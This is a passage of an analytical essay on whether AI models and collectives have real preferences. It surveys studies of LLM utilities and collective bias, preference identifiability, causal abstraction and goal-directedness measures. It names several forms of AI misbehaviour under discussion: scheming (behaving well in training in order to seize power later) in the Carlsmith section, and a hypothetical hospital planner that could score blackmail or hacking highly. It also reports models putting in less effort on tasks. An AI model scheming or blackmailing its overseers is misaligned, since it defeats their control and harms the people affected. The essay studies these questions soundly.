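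Honeybee swarms choose a home in much the same way. A scout that finds a suitable hollow returns to the swarm and dances to direct other bees to it. The biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues found that she dances more circuits for a better site, and fewer each time she comes back. Suppose she begins with 90 circuits for a good site or 30 for a poor one, and drops 15 after each trip. She dances 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits for the good site, and 30 + 15 = 45 for the poor one, so a threefold difference in her first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in recruiting. When Seeley and Susannah Buhrman gave swarms one good nest box and four mediocre ones, the swarms took the good one in four trials out of five, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

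These colonies rank nests, though no individual ant or bee needs to, and the thresholds and dances explain how. A biologist can explain why a colony moved into the darker nest by citing its preference for dark nests, and can test this explanation by making another nest darker.

### Collective bias in groups of language models

Groups of AI models can also favour options their members don't seem to favour. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a language model. In each round, two copies each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five rounds, but the prompt didn't mention a wider group. All 24 copies were usually using the same letter by the fifteenth round of play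 across the population.

If the copies were unbiased, each letter should win equally often over many runs, but some letters won much more often than others. For two of the four models, the copies' first choices, made with no history, showed no significant bias. The order of the list can't explain the result either, because the researchers shuffled it every time.

To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters. Copies almost always kept their letter after a match and almost always switched after a mismatch. The bias first appeared in their third interaction. After one particular sequence of two failures with the letters M and Q, copies chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters in that sequence were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. A small asymmetry like this grew as copies met the favoured letter more often.

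So a single copy did have the bias, but its first move didn't show it. Testing one copy with every possible history would have revealed it. The result is a good example of a preference that is easy to miss by testing the parts in the obvious way, but not of one that the parts lack altogether.

A population that has agreed on the less favoured letter keeps using it, much as a Hopfield network can settle in either of two states. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable each agreement was by adding copies that always chose the other letter. With enough of these copies, the whole population switched, and it took more of them to overturn the favoured letter than the less favoured one. The population's preference therefore affects how it responds to an intervention, as well as which letter it usually agrees on.

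### Fitting utilities to a language model

A single language model contains many interacting parts too, and nobody designed them to add up to one ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether they do. They described 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and always presented each pair in both orders.

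They then fitted a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised for noisy choices. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, this gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The better one set of utilities predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the more nearly the model has a single ranking. The majority-vote chooser would do badly, since any ranking gets at least one of its three pairs wrong.

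The fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models more closely. Mazeika and colleagues also picked outcomes in threes and counted how often the choices formed a cycle. Random choices would form one a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

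In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of countries. The model again ranked the countries when a four-point scale forced it to favour one country's lives over another's. When a five-point scale included "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison among eleven countries. In other experiments with five models, reversing the order of the answer options on an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When the models judged job applicants' cover letters, their preferences also varied with the number of points on the scale and with whether they had to explain their reasoning first.

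Mazeika and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. The two sets of results are compatible, because rewording a question is different from changing which answers are available. A high correlation over 500 outcomes also depends mostly on large gaps, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid, so it is weak evidence about small differences. It could stay high even if the order of the countries changed completely.

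GPT-4o's choices about countries could even fit a single ranking, with treating all lives equally first and the countries below it in some order. But then "GPT-4o values Japanese lives more" would explain only what it does when it can't treat lives equally. Flanigan and Si (2026) make a related point about people in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone with several important priorities may be unable to settle a comparison between them, and forcing an answer can distort what a researcher learns. Their results suggest that researchers can learn people's preferences with considerably fewer questions by letting them report indecision.

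A similar dispute concerns models that always choose the option labelled A. GPT-4o did this when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, in either order, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference by always saying A when it has to answer. They average the two orders, which turns such cases into a 50–50 split and improves the fit. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) objects that averaging makes a bias towards a letter look the same as real neutrality. If a model adds one point to whatever is labelled A, it will always say A when choosing between options worth 3 and 3.5 points, and the average will hide a real preference for the better one.

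### Replications and choices with consequences

Later studies mostly agree that the fit is good, but disagree about how much it explains. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) made 20 models work on the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices among questions to answer. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. For choices among tasks from different occupations, however, it was only −0.25 without those models, which could easily be chance. The researchers preferred to include all the models because a cycle is incoherent whether or not a position bias produced it. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but less so for judging whether it has a ranking underneath its bias.

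Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, they preferred its work 76.8 per cent of the time.

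The models could therefore have written better than they usually did, but a prize they ranked highly did not lead them to. They may not have believed in the prize, though the consequences in the prompt did sometimes matter. Their work was worse when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. Either way, a ranking that explains nearly all of a model's answers to "which would you prefer?" seems to explain nothing about how hard the model works for the outcomes it ranks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. Preferences fitted to models' answers did not reliably predict what the models did in the last round of economic games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the models got for themselves.

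Coherence also depends on whose preferences a model is expressing. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models gave numerical judgements of a described person's preferences among flights, apartments or hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the numbers. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that each of nine models gave stable answers about travel, restaurants and products, even when the prompt changed, but that the models disagreed with one another. The results may differ partly because asking for a price demands more consistency than asking for a favourite. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that Rozen and colleagues found in 2024 that models' values formed a coherent, humanlike structure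 only when the prompt gave the model a personality. If so, the ranking may belong to the persona rather than to the model.

### How much incoherence an explanation can bear

The majority-vote chooser has a preference between any two options. It takes A over B because two of its parts favour A, and it would take B if part 3 changed sides. But its choices between some pairs don't let us infer its choice between another. If the adding chooser takes A over C and C over B, we can infer that it will take A over B. The majority-vote chooser takes B over C and C over A, so the same reasoning would wrongly predict that it takes B over A. Its preferences can explain single choices, but not a pattern across many choices, which is what a value is supposed to explain.

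Some incoherence is harmless, because a system with one ranking will still produce cycles if its choices are noisy. Suppose a system takes A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time, and A over C 95 per cent of the time. Asked about each pair once, it will give answers that form a cycle about 7 per cent of the time. The voting chooser, by contrast, produces the same cycle every time. A rate of cycles therefore means little until researchers repeat the questions and see whether the same cycles recur. Mistakes between nearly equal options also do less damage than mistakes between options that are far apart.

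A preference that changes with the situation can still explain behaviour if the explanation mentions the situation and someone can say in advance which preference will apply. If every new question format needs its own ranking, the rankings reflect the formats as much as the model. To test whether a ranking holds across formats, researchers can fit utilities to answers in some formats and use them to predict answers in others, including choices that the model then has to act on. Few of the language-model studies did this, and those that came closest, on effort and on economic games, found that the utilities predicted poorly.

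A finer test checks whether the sizes of the leads add up. In Thurstone's model, they must if all the options are equally noisy, and each lead can be calculated from a choice probability. If a system takes A over B 69 per cent of the time, A leads B by half a standard unit. If it takes B over C 84 per cent of the time, B leads C by one unit. A should then lead C by one and a half units, so the system should take A over C about 93 per cent of the time. Large and repeated departures from this would show that the choices can't be explained by assigning each option a single number, even if the choices never formed a cycle.

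Researchers who can alter a model's activations, for example by steering along a preference vector, could also raise the value of one option and see how its comparisons with the others change. In the adding chooser, raising part 2's score for A by 3.5 points increases A's lead over each rival by 3.5. In the voting chooser, the same change reverses the vote between A and C, but A still beats B by two votes to one.

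## Is there a fact about which preference a system has?

The adding chooser takes A over C, C over B and A over B. If it takes what it prefers, only one ranking fits those choices: A, then C, then B. But if it always takes the option it likes least, the same choices mean that it likes B best and A least. The same problem arises with people. They often choose badly, so anyone who wants to know what they prefer has to decide which of their choices were mistakes.

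### Opposite preferences behind the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem precise. They describe a person by a pair. One half is a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation and does the job of a utility function. The other half is a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour, and so includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person's behaviour π if

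*p*(*R*) = π.

In the chooser's case, one pair is the totals 9, 7 and 8 with a planner that takes the highest, and another is −9, −7 and −8 with a planner that takes the lowest. Both planners take A whenever it is available, and C when it isn't. The same reversal works for any pair, because reversing both the sign of the rewards and the way the planner responds to them leaves its choices unchanged.

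Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. For example, a system's reward function might value B at a million while its planner still picks A every time.

Watching for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Tony and Vincent were an easier case, because their preferences would have led to different choices if both had believed Vesuvio was open. The problem is also worse than the familiar one that utilities have no fixed scale, because reversing the sign of every utility reverses the preferences.

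### Why simplicity doesn't help

A natural reply is that we should accept the simplest pair of planner and reward function, just as scientists prefer simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For every pair, applying the planner to the reward function yields the behaviour and takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

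But some very odd pairs are almost as simple as that. In one, the person values nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour. In another, whatever the person does in each situation has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, so the person never makes a mistake. The intended pair and its opposite differ by little more than a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them either.

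Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the pair most of us would accept is more complex than the odd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that treats this effect as a bias has to specify its size in each case, whereas the odd pairs just reproduce the behaviour. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the pair most of us would accept has the shortest program. That language would be strange, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

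Despite this result, simplicity can still show that a chooser's choices follow a ranking, which is what compression was supposed to show. A ranking of twenty options takes about 61 bits to write down, and a short rule then gives the chooser's choice from every one of more than a million menus. The shortest program for its behaviour will almost certainly contain that ranking in some form. The pair in which the chooser values nothing also includes the ranking, but as part of the planner, so simplicity can't show whether to call the ranking a preference.

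### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that behaviour alone can't establish. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning the probability that they take an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. On this assumption, people usually take better options but sometimes take worse ones, which rules out the minimiser.

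Inferring preferences by treating mistakes as random works badly when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose Ainslie's man plans every night to go running and then stays in bed. We will infer that he prefers his bed if we model his mistakes as random, but we could infer that he prefers the run if we model impatience as a flaw in his planning. Armstrong and Mindermann mention researchers who inferred people's preferences and this kind of impatience together, but those researchers had already classed impatience as a bias rather than a taste. Both descriptions fit everything the man does, including putting his alarm clock on the far side of the room.

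The assumption that a system usually takes what it prefers needs little justification if preferences are dispositions to choose, as Guala holds. A system that reliably took what it preferred least, while knowing what it was doing, would make no sense. The assumption seems right for the chooser. Suppose an engineer opens it and finds totals of −9, −7 and −8 for A, B and C, and a circuit that selects the lowest. She can check this by adding 2 to C's total. It becomes −6, and the machine still takes A, whereas in a machine that had totals of 9, 7 and 8 and selected the highest, C would have risen to 10 and won. She has found out how the machine codes its preferences, but she has no reason to think that it dislikes A.

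The definition is less satisfying for people, because they don't only choose. They also feel glad or sorry afterwards, make resolutions, and ask for help in keeping them. If all of this evidence is consistent, it is reasonable to say that someone keeps doing what they would rather not do. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on people's own assessments, which can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They also cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. These findings are a good reason to distrust any single report, but they don't show that the evidence as a whole is worthless.

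People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Successful prediction can't justify these assumptions, since every pairing of preferences with a way of acting on them that fits the behaviour predicts it equally well. The assumptions have to come from what we mean by wanting something, or from evidence about how the person works inside.

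### Flies or black dots

We may know that a system takes what it prefers without knowing what it prefers. Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. In the frog's surroundings, small black dots are often flies, so a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the frog's target could always be "a fly or a black dot or something else that sets it off".

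AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes how Fodor used the problem to attack the theory of natural selection. He argued that selection can't favour the frogs that aim at flies in particular, because both kinds of frog are equally well fed. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that Fodor had wrongly assumed there was a perfectly definite inner goal for selection to act on. The essay adds that representations are always fuzzy, because they are human abstractions from regular behaviour.

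A more careful version of this reply is that a preference is only as precise as the distinctions the system makes. Suppose a frog snaps at flies, tossed lead pellets and any other small dark thing that moves, but not at large or pale things. We can say that it goes for small dark moving things, and that there is no further fact about whether it really wants flies. The frog's preference is still fairly specific, since it excludes most of what is in the pond.

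The problem with this reply is that the frog now makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet. A biologist could still call it a mistake, because frogs snap as they do because snapping fed their ancestors, but that standard comes from the history of the species, and this frog may have nothing in it that corresponds to the difference between food and pellets. The frog's later behaviour would be better evidence. If it spat pellets out and stopped snapping at them after a few, it would be distinguishing them from food, and we could say that it had been after food.

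Fodor was right that a system's history can leave open which goal it has, but its present state may still settle the question. For example, the maze-solving network's training rewarded going to the cheese and going to the corner about equally, yet later tests showed that it had some tendency towards each.

If no possible test could distinguish two descriptions of a preference, an explanation is just as good if it leaves open which one applies. Someone who says the frog snapped because it wanted a fly is wrong only if they mean it wouldn't have snapped at a pellet.

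### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers could try to settle the remaining questions by proposing an algorithm in which a variable stands for the preference, then using causal abstraction to test whether the network follows it. As Geiger and colleagues recognised, the result depends on how freely the researchers may translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables.

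Suppose that four prompts give one unit in a network the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A researcher suspects that the unit records whether the network likes a task, and that it likes the first and last. No single cut-off separates those two from the others, but a more flexible mapping can label 0.1 and 0.9 "likes" and 0.4 and 0.6 "dislikes". Such a mapping can produce any of the sixteen ways to divide four prompts into liked and disliked, while a cut-off can produce eight. With a thousand prompts, a cut-off can produce only 2,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible divisions. A cut-off would therefore be very unlikely to fit all thousand prompts by chance, whereas a mapping with no limits would fit them whatever the network was doing.

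Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If a network solves a task, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for that task counts as an abstraction of it. Two assumptions do most of the work. One is that different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. The activations then identify the input, and a complicated enough mapping can look up whatever value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. The other is that some pattern of activations at each layer would produce each possible output. When a researcher swaps in a value from another input, the mapping can translate the result into a pattern that gives the answer the algorithm requires. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, that the network has enough units in a suitable order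 and that it gets the task right.)

This threatens the distinction that interventionists draw between the chooser and the lookup table, which contains nothing corresponding to A's total. If a network met these assumptions and made the same choices, researchers could find A's total in it using one unrestricted mapping and the table using another. The test then could not help them decide whether the network had a preference or a list of answers.

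Sutter and colleagues also showed that the problem arises in practice. They returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of items either both match or both fail to match. When they used rotations as the mappings, as Geiger and colleagues had, swaps agreed with the algorithm much less often in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the comparisons were easiest to find. With a flexible mapping, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were still random, the most complex mapping reached more than 80 per cent agreement.

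Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models could complete sentences about who receives something. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they compared the models with records the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet flexible mappings made untrained models of every size agree with the algorithm on every swap. An untrained model has no method for working out who received the mango, so the method must have come from the mapping.

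### Limits on the mapping

An obvious remedy is to allow only rotations. In the largest model, agreement under rotations rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did and came close to perfect only at the end, as it should in a good test. But agreement was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may produce some of the agreement itself. There is also evidence that networks store some information in ways that no rotation would reveal, so a test limited to rotations could miss a preference stored that way. Without the limit, though, a researcher can find any preference at all. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two risks.

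A unit usually begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so later units can immediately use whatever a weighted sum can extract. If extracting a preference takes far more computation than the rest of the network performs, the network probably isn't using that preference. The flexible mapping for the matching task had ten layers, compared with three in the network. This is only a rule of thumb, because later layers can also combine information in complicated ways, but it would have ruled out the most suspicious successes.

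Testing a mapping on unseen cases also helps, if they differ enough from the cases used to fit it. The usual practice of holding back some of the data isn't enough, because the mappings often worked on new examples of the same kind, even for untrained networks. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. A mapping that had found how a model keeps track of people should have worked on new names.

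By these standards, the evidence for a preference vector in Gemma is fairly good, since Gilg and colleagues used a weighted sum and tested it on new topics and against random directions. The triviality result doesn't apply to a single direction that passes such tests, whatever it represents.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Other researchers avoid the inside of the system and ask how well a goal predicts its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on Dennett's intentional stance. For a single decision among *n* actions, their measure is

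MEG = max over β of E[ log *p*_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ],

where *d* is what the system does in situation *s*, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The prediction *p*_β comes from the noisy rule described above, with probabilities proportional to exp(β*U*) for a utility function *U*. The number β measures how strongly the system favours higher utility. In words, the measure takes the version of the goal hypothesis that predicts best and asks how much better it predicts than random guessing. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

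Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 2, which predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

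A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure therefore can't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, which is the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs show. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance at a goal. That would break the tie by assuming that systems pursue what they tend to get.

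The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. Suppose an experimenter offers all three pairs of options equally often, and utility depends only on which option the chooser gets. The adding chooser then scores 0.69. The majority-vote chooser scores 0, even though it always chooses the same way from a given pair, because no set of utilities predicts its cycle of choices better than a coin toss. But if utility can also depend on which pair was on offer, the majority-vote chooser scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues warn more generally that any system without randomness looks perfectly goal-directed if its supposed goal is just to do what it does.

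One of their experiments resembles the frog case. They calculated the best behaviour for an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area of one to four squares. The larger the area, the lower the agent's score for that goal, because more ways of behaving would reach it and success was weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the function they had used to calculate its behaviour.

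### The missing cheese and the two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their first example, a mouse is in a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that badly wants some can't be distinguished from one that is wandering about. They conclude that, without qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

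MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which seems to answer this. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviour there is still equally directed at cheese. They are right that a zero doesn't mean the mouse has no interest in cheese, since a mouse can want cheese where there is none, just as sugar is soluble when it is dry. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way, so the mouse has to be tested in a grid that contains some.

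In the second example, two mice smell the same cheese and decide at the same moment which way to go. Each can ignore what the other does if they will share the cheese, but if they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, and the measure assumes there are none. Game theory provides methods for such cases, but a researcher has to assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing and how much each knows about the other. If one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, it also has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

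A quantity can be hard to calculate without being subjective. Nobody can work out whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess, but there is an answer. The need to choose a model is a better objection, because two researchers could choose differently and get different scores, but they could test some of these choices. If one mouse behaves the same whether or not the other is there, a model in which it responds to its rival is wrong. The mouse example shows that one measure is unsuitable for interacting agents, which matters for colonies and groups of AI models. It doesn't show that every measure must be unsuitable for them.

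Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that people can always describe a goal more or less finely. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It may only be looking for something yellow, in which case its goal depends partly on what the yellow thing happens to be. Some of these possibilities differ in what the mouse would do, so an experimenter could test them by offering it yellow wax, or cheese after a large meal. Where no test can distinguish them, the answer about the frog applies.

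They doubt that looking inside would do better. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but this classifier did no better than chance. They infer that a goal can't be read from the weights because so many different sets of weights can produce it. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because another kind of classifier might have succeeded. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would presumably have shown which one it had learned.

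They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a model of it, not a property of the system alone. That seems correct, but less damaging than their title suggests. A passenger on a train and a farmer in a field will also measure the train's speed differently, but once they agree what to measure it against, the speed has a definite value. Similarly, once a researcher has fixed the outcomes, the situations and the decision rule, how well a goal predicts behaviour is a fact about the system.

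### Whether distributed encoding makes it worse

The argument from behaviour applies equally to localised and distributed preferences, because it doesn't depend on what is inside the system. One could describe a thermostat with a single dial as trying to reach 20 degrees or as trying, and always failing, to avoid it. The disjunction problem doesn't depend on how the preference is encoded either. If a single neuron made the frog snap, and both flies and pellets set it off, the question of what the frog was trying to catch would be just as open.

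Distribution does matter when researchers look for a preference inside the system. They can read a thermostat's dial without a complicated mapping, but they have to search for one to read a preference spread over thousands of units. The more kinds of mapping they try, the more likely they are to find a match by accident. How serious this problem is depends on the code. If a weighted sum can recover the distributed preference, the problem is not much worse than for a localised one. In the two-unit network that stored *v* + *n* and *v* − *n*, for example, the preference was fully distributed, but halving the sum of the units recovered it.

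The second difference is that a distributed system may not physically separate what it values from how it chooses. The thermostat's dial is separate from its switch, and the chooser's scores are separate from its selector. This gives an engineer a physical reason to count the scores, and not the selector, as what the system values. Network A has no such division, because the same weights do everything. If it stored preferences instead of propositions, there would be much less reason to choose one pair of reward function and planner over another. The scale that Gemma's personas seem to share suggests that a network might still have a division that researchers could find by experiment.

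### What could narrow the candidates

The most useful evidence comes from situations where the candidate preferences predict different choices. Moving the cheese away from the corner revealed more about the maze network's goals than any number of extra training mazes could have. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that keep predicting its behaviour when its circumstances change, while spurious goals only happen to fit one set of them.

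Interventions inside the system can distinguish between candidates that fit its behaviour equally well, such as the lookup table and the chooser. For this to work, researchers need to choose a simple kind of mapping before they see the results, apply the same method to an untrained network and test the mapping on new kinds of cases. If several candidates still fit the results, researchers can look for an intervention where those candidates predict different outcomes.

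Some ties will remain, because two candidates can agree about every choice and every intervention. They then differ only in how they describe the system, and either will explain what it does. Most readers will accept this about the signs of the numbers in the chooser, but it is harder to accept about the man who stays in bed. We can explain his mornings equally well by saying that he prefers his bed at six, or that he prefers the run but is impatient. But a friend who wants to help him has to know whether to wake him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out and that makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

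## What follows for ascribing values to AI systems

AI developers are in much the same position as the friend of the man who stays in bed. To decide which models to release, they need to know how a model will behave in situations they haven't tested. If the model's good behaviour comes from something like a value, that behaviour may well continue there. If "value" is only a name for what the model did in the tests, they have less reason to expect this.

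### The goal slot

Much of the debate is about scheming, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He observes that some people analyse scheming as though an AI had a "goal slot" cleanly separable from its "goal-achieving engine", which includes its knowledge of the world and its ability to work out means to an end. On this view, if someone changed the goal in the slot, the engine would immediately start working towards the new one.

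A satnav has a goal slot, so when a driver types in a new address, the same map and software find a route to it. A commuter who has only memorised the turns between home and work has no such slot and has to learn new turns to go anywhere else.

Carlsmith describes the slot as an assumption and doubts that people have one. He calls an AI's goal-directedness "clean" if the AI divides into a goal and an engine for achieving it, and "messy" if it arises from a mix of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations activate, as in shard theory. He thinks people are in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie because they walked past the jar.

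In a messy system, values and skills can be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror at the work will distract him and make him handle the animals too gently. An AI that only pretended to share its developers' aims might have a disadvantage similar to Bob's.

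Messiness also affects how training could produce a schemer. Training changes a network's weights in tiny steps, each of which should improve its performance. Carlsmith asks whether any tiny change to a man's brain could turn him from someone who mainly wants to see his family this week into someone who mainly cares about the distant future. This seems unlikely, because many of his habits and much of what he pays attention to would have to change too. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out something similar in a network. People have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve. For example, some once thought that eyes could not have evolved.

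### The case for goal reductionism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who wrote the AI Optimists essay about Fodor's frog, reject the idea of a goal slot. They use "goal realism" for the view that an AI's goals are fundamental and explain the rest of its behaviour. They instead defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. On this view, the AI learns many habits that different situations activate, and people may or may not find it useful to sum them up as a goal.

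Belrose and Pope are responding to an argument that counts goals. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well in training and wait for a chance to pursue it, while far fewer goals would make the AI behave well without that ulterior motive. If training is about equally likely to produce any goal that earns high reward, it will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that we can't assume equal probabilities just because we don't know the real ones. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that this assumption is sometimes reasonable for fundamental variables, but Belrose and Pope argue that goals aren't fundamental.

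One of their reasons is that goal slots are inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current one. The satnav needs a map of the whole country, while the commuter needs only her list of turns. But to travel between any two of 1,000 towns, a driver would need 999,000 separate lists, and a map would take up far less space. Carlsmith accepts that local habits are quicker and more efficient within a narrow range of tasks, but he considers the demand for AIs that can do many different things one of the best reasons to expect more flexible reasoning about goals.

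Belrose and Pope also argue that an agent's goals can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation, which suggests to them that behaviour is more basic than goals. They admit that this argument isn't airtight. Even if no illness could change without a change in the symptoms it would cause in some possible circumstances, the symptoms wouldn't explain the illness. Likewise, any change to A's total in the three-part chooser would show up in the chooser's choice from some possible menu, but its choices don't produce the total.

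### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit goal inside an AI may not describe what the AI as a whole is trying to do. They imagine a system that plans operations for a hospital. It prompts a language model for *N* plans, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. Avoiding lawsuits is an explicit goal inside this system, but on their argument it may not be the goal of the system as a whole.

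An invented example shows why this may be wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of the language model's plans are for ordinary surgery, and that the classifier estimates a 2 per cent chance of a lawsuit for each of them. Another 9.9 per cent add safety checks, and the estimate for these is 1 per cent. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and the estimate is 0.1 per cent. What the hospital does then depends on how many plans the system compares.

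| Plans compared | Ordinary surgery | Surgery with extra checks | Cleaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, but the hospital's behaviour changes with the number of plans. The classifier has no effect with one plan, makes a careful hospital slightly more careful with ten, and stops the hospital from operating with 10,000. Belrose and Pope conclude that the classifier adjusts the language model's habits rather than supplying the system's true goal.

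They add that comparing even more plans wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers or hack the computer it runs on. The classifier learned which features distinguished past plans that led to lawsuits from those that didn't, and a plan can score very well on those features by mentioning cleaning and checks. They acknowledge that a real AI probably wouldn't pick from a random batch of plans, but they expect anything that selects by an inner score to behave similarly.

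The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from the label on one of its parts, but it doesn't show that goals explain nothing. The system's preference comes from the language model and the classifier together, as the chooser's comes from its scores and its rule for combining them. An engineer could test this by replacing the classifier with one that estimates cost. The replacement would change nothing if the system considered only one plan, but it might change nearly every decision if the system compared 10,000.

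With 10,000 plans, the single aim of getting the lowest score from the classifier also describes the system almost perfectly. This is dangerous even though it isn't scheming, because patients who need surgery won't get it. The argument about blackmail also depends on the classifier judging only how plans read. A system that predicted each plan's consequences, and counted a threat that prevented a lawsuit as a success, could give blackmail a very good score.

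### Explicit goals in reasoning

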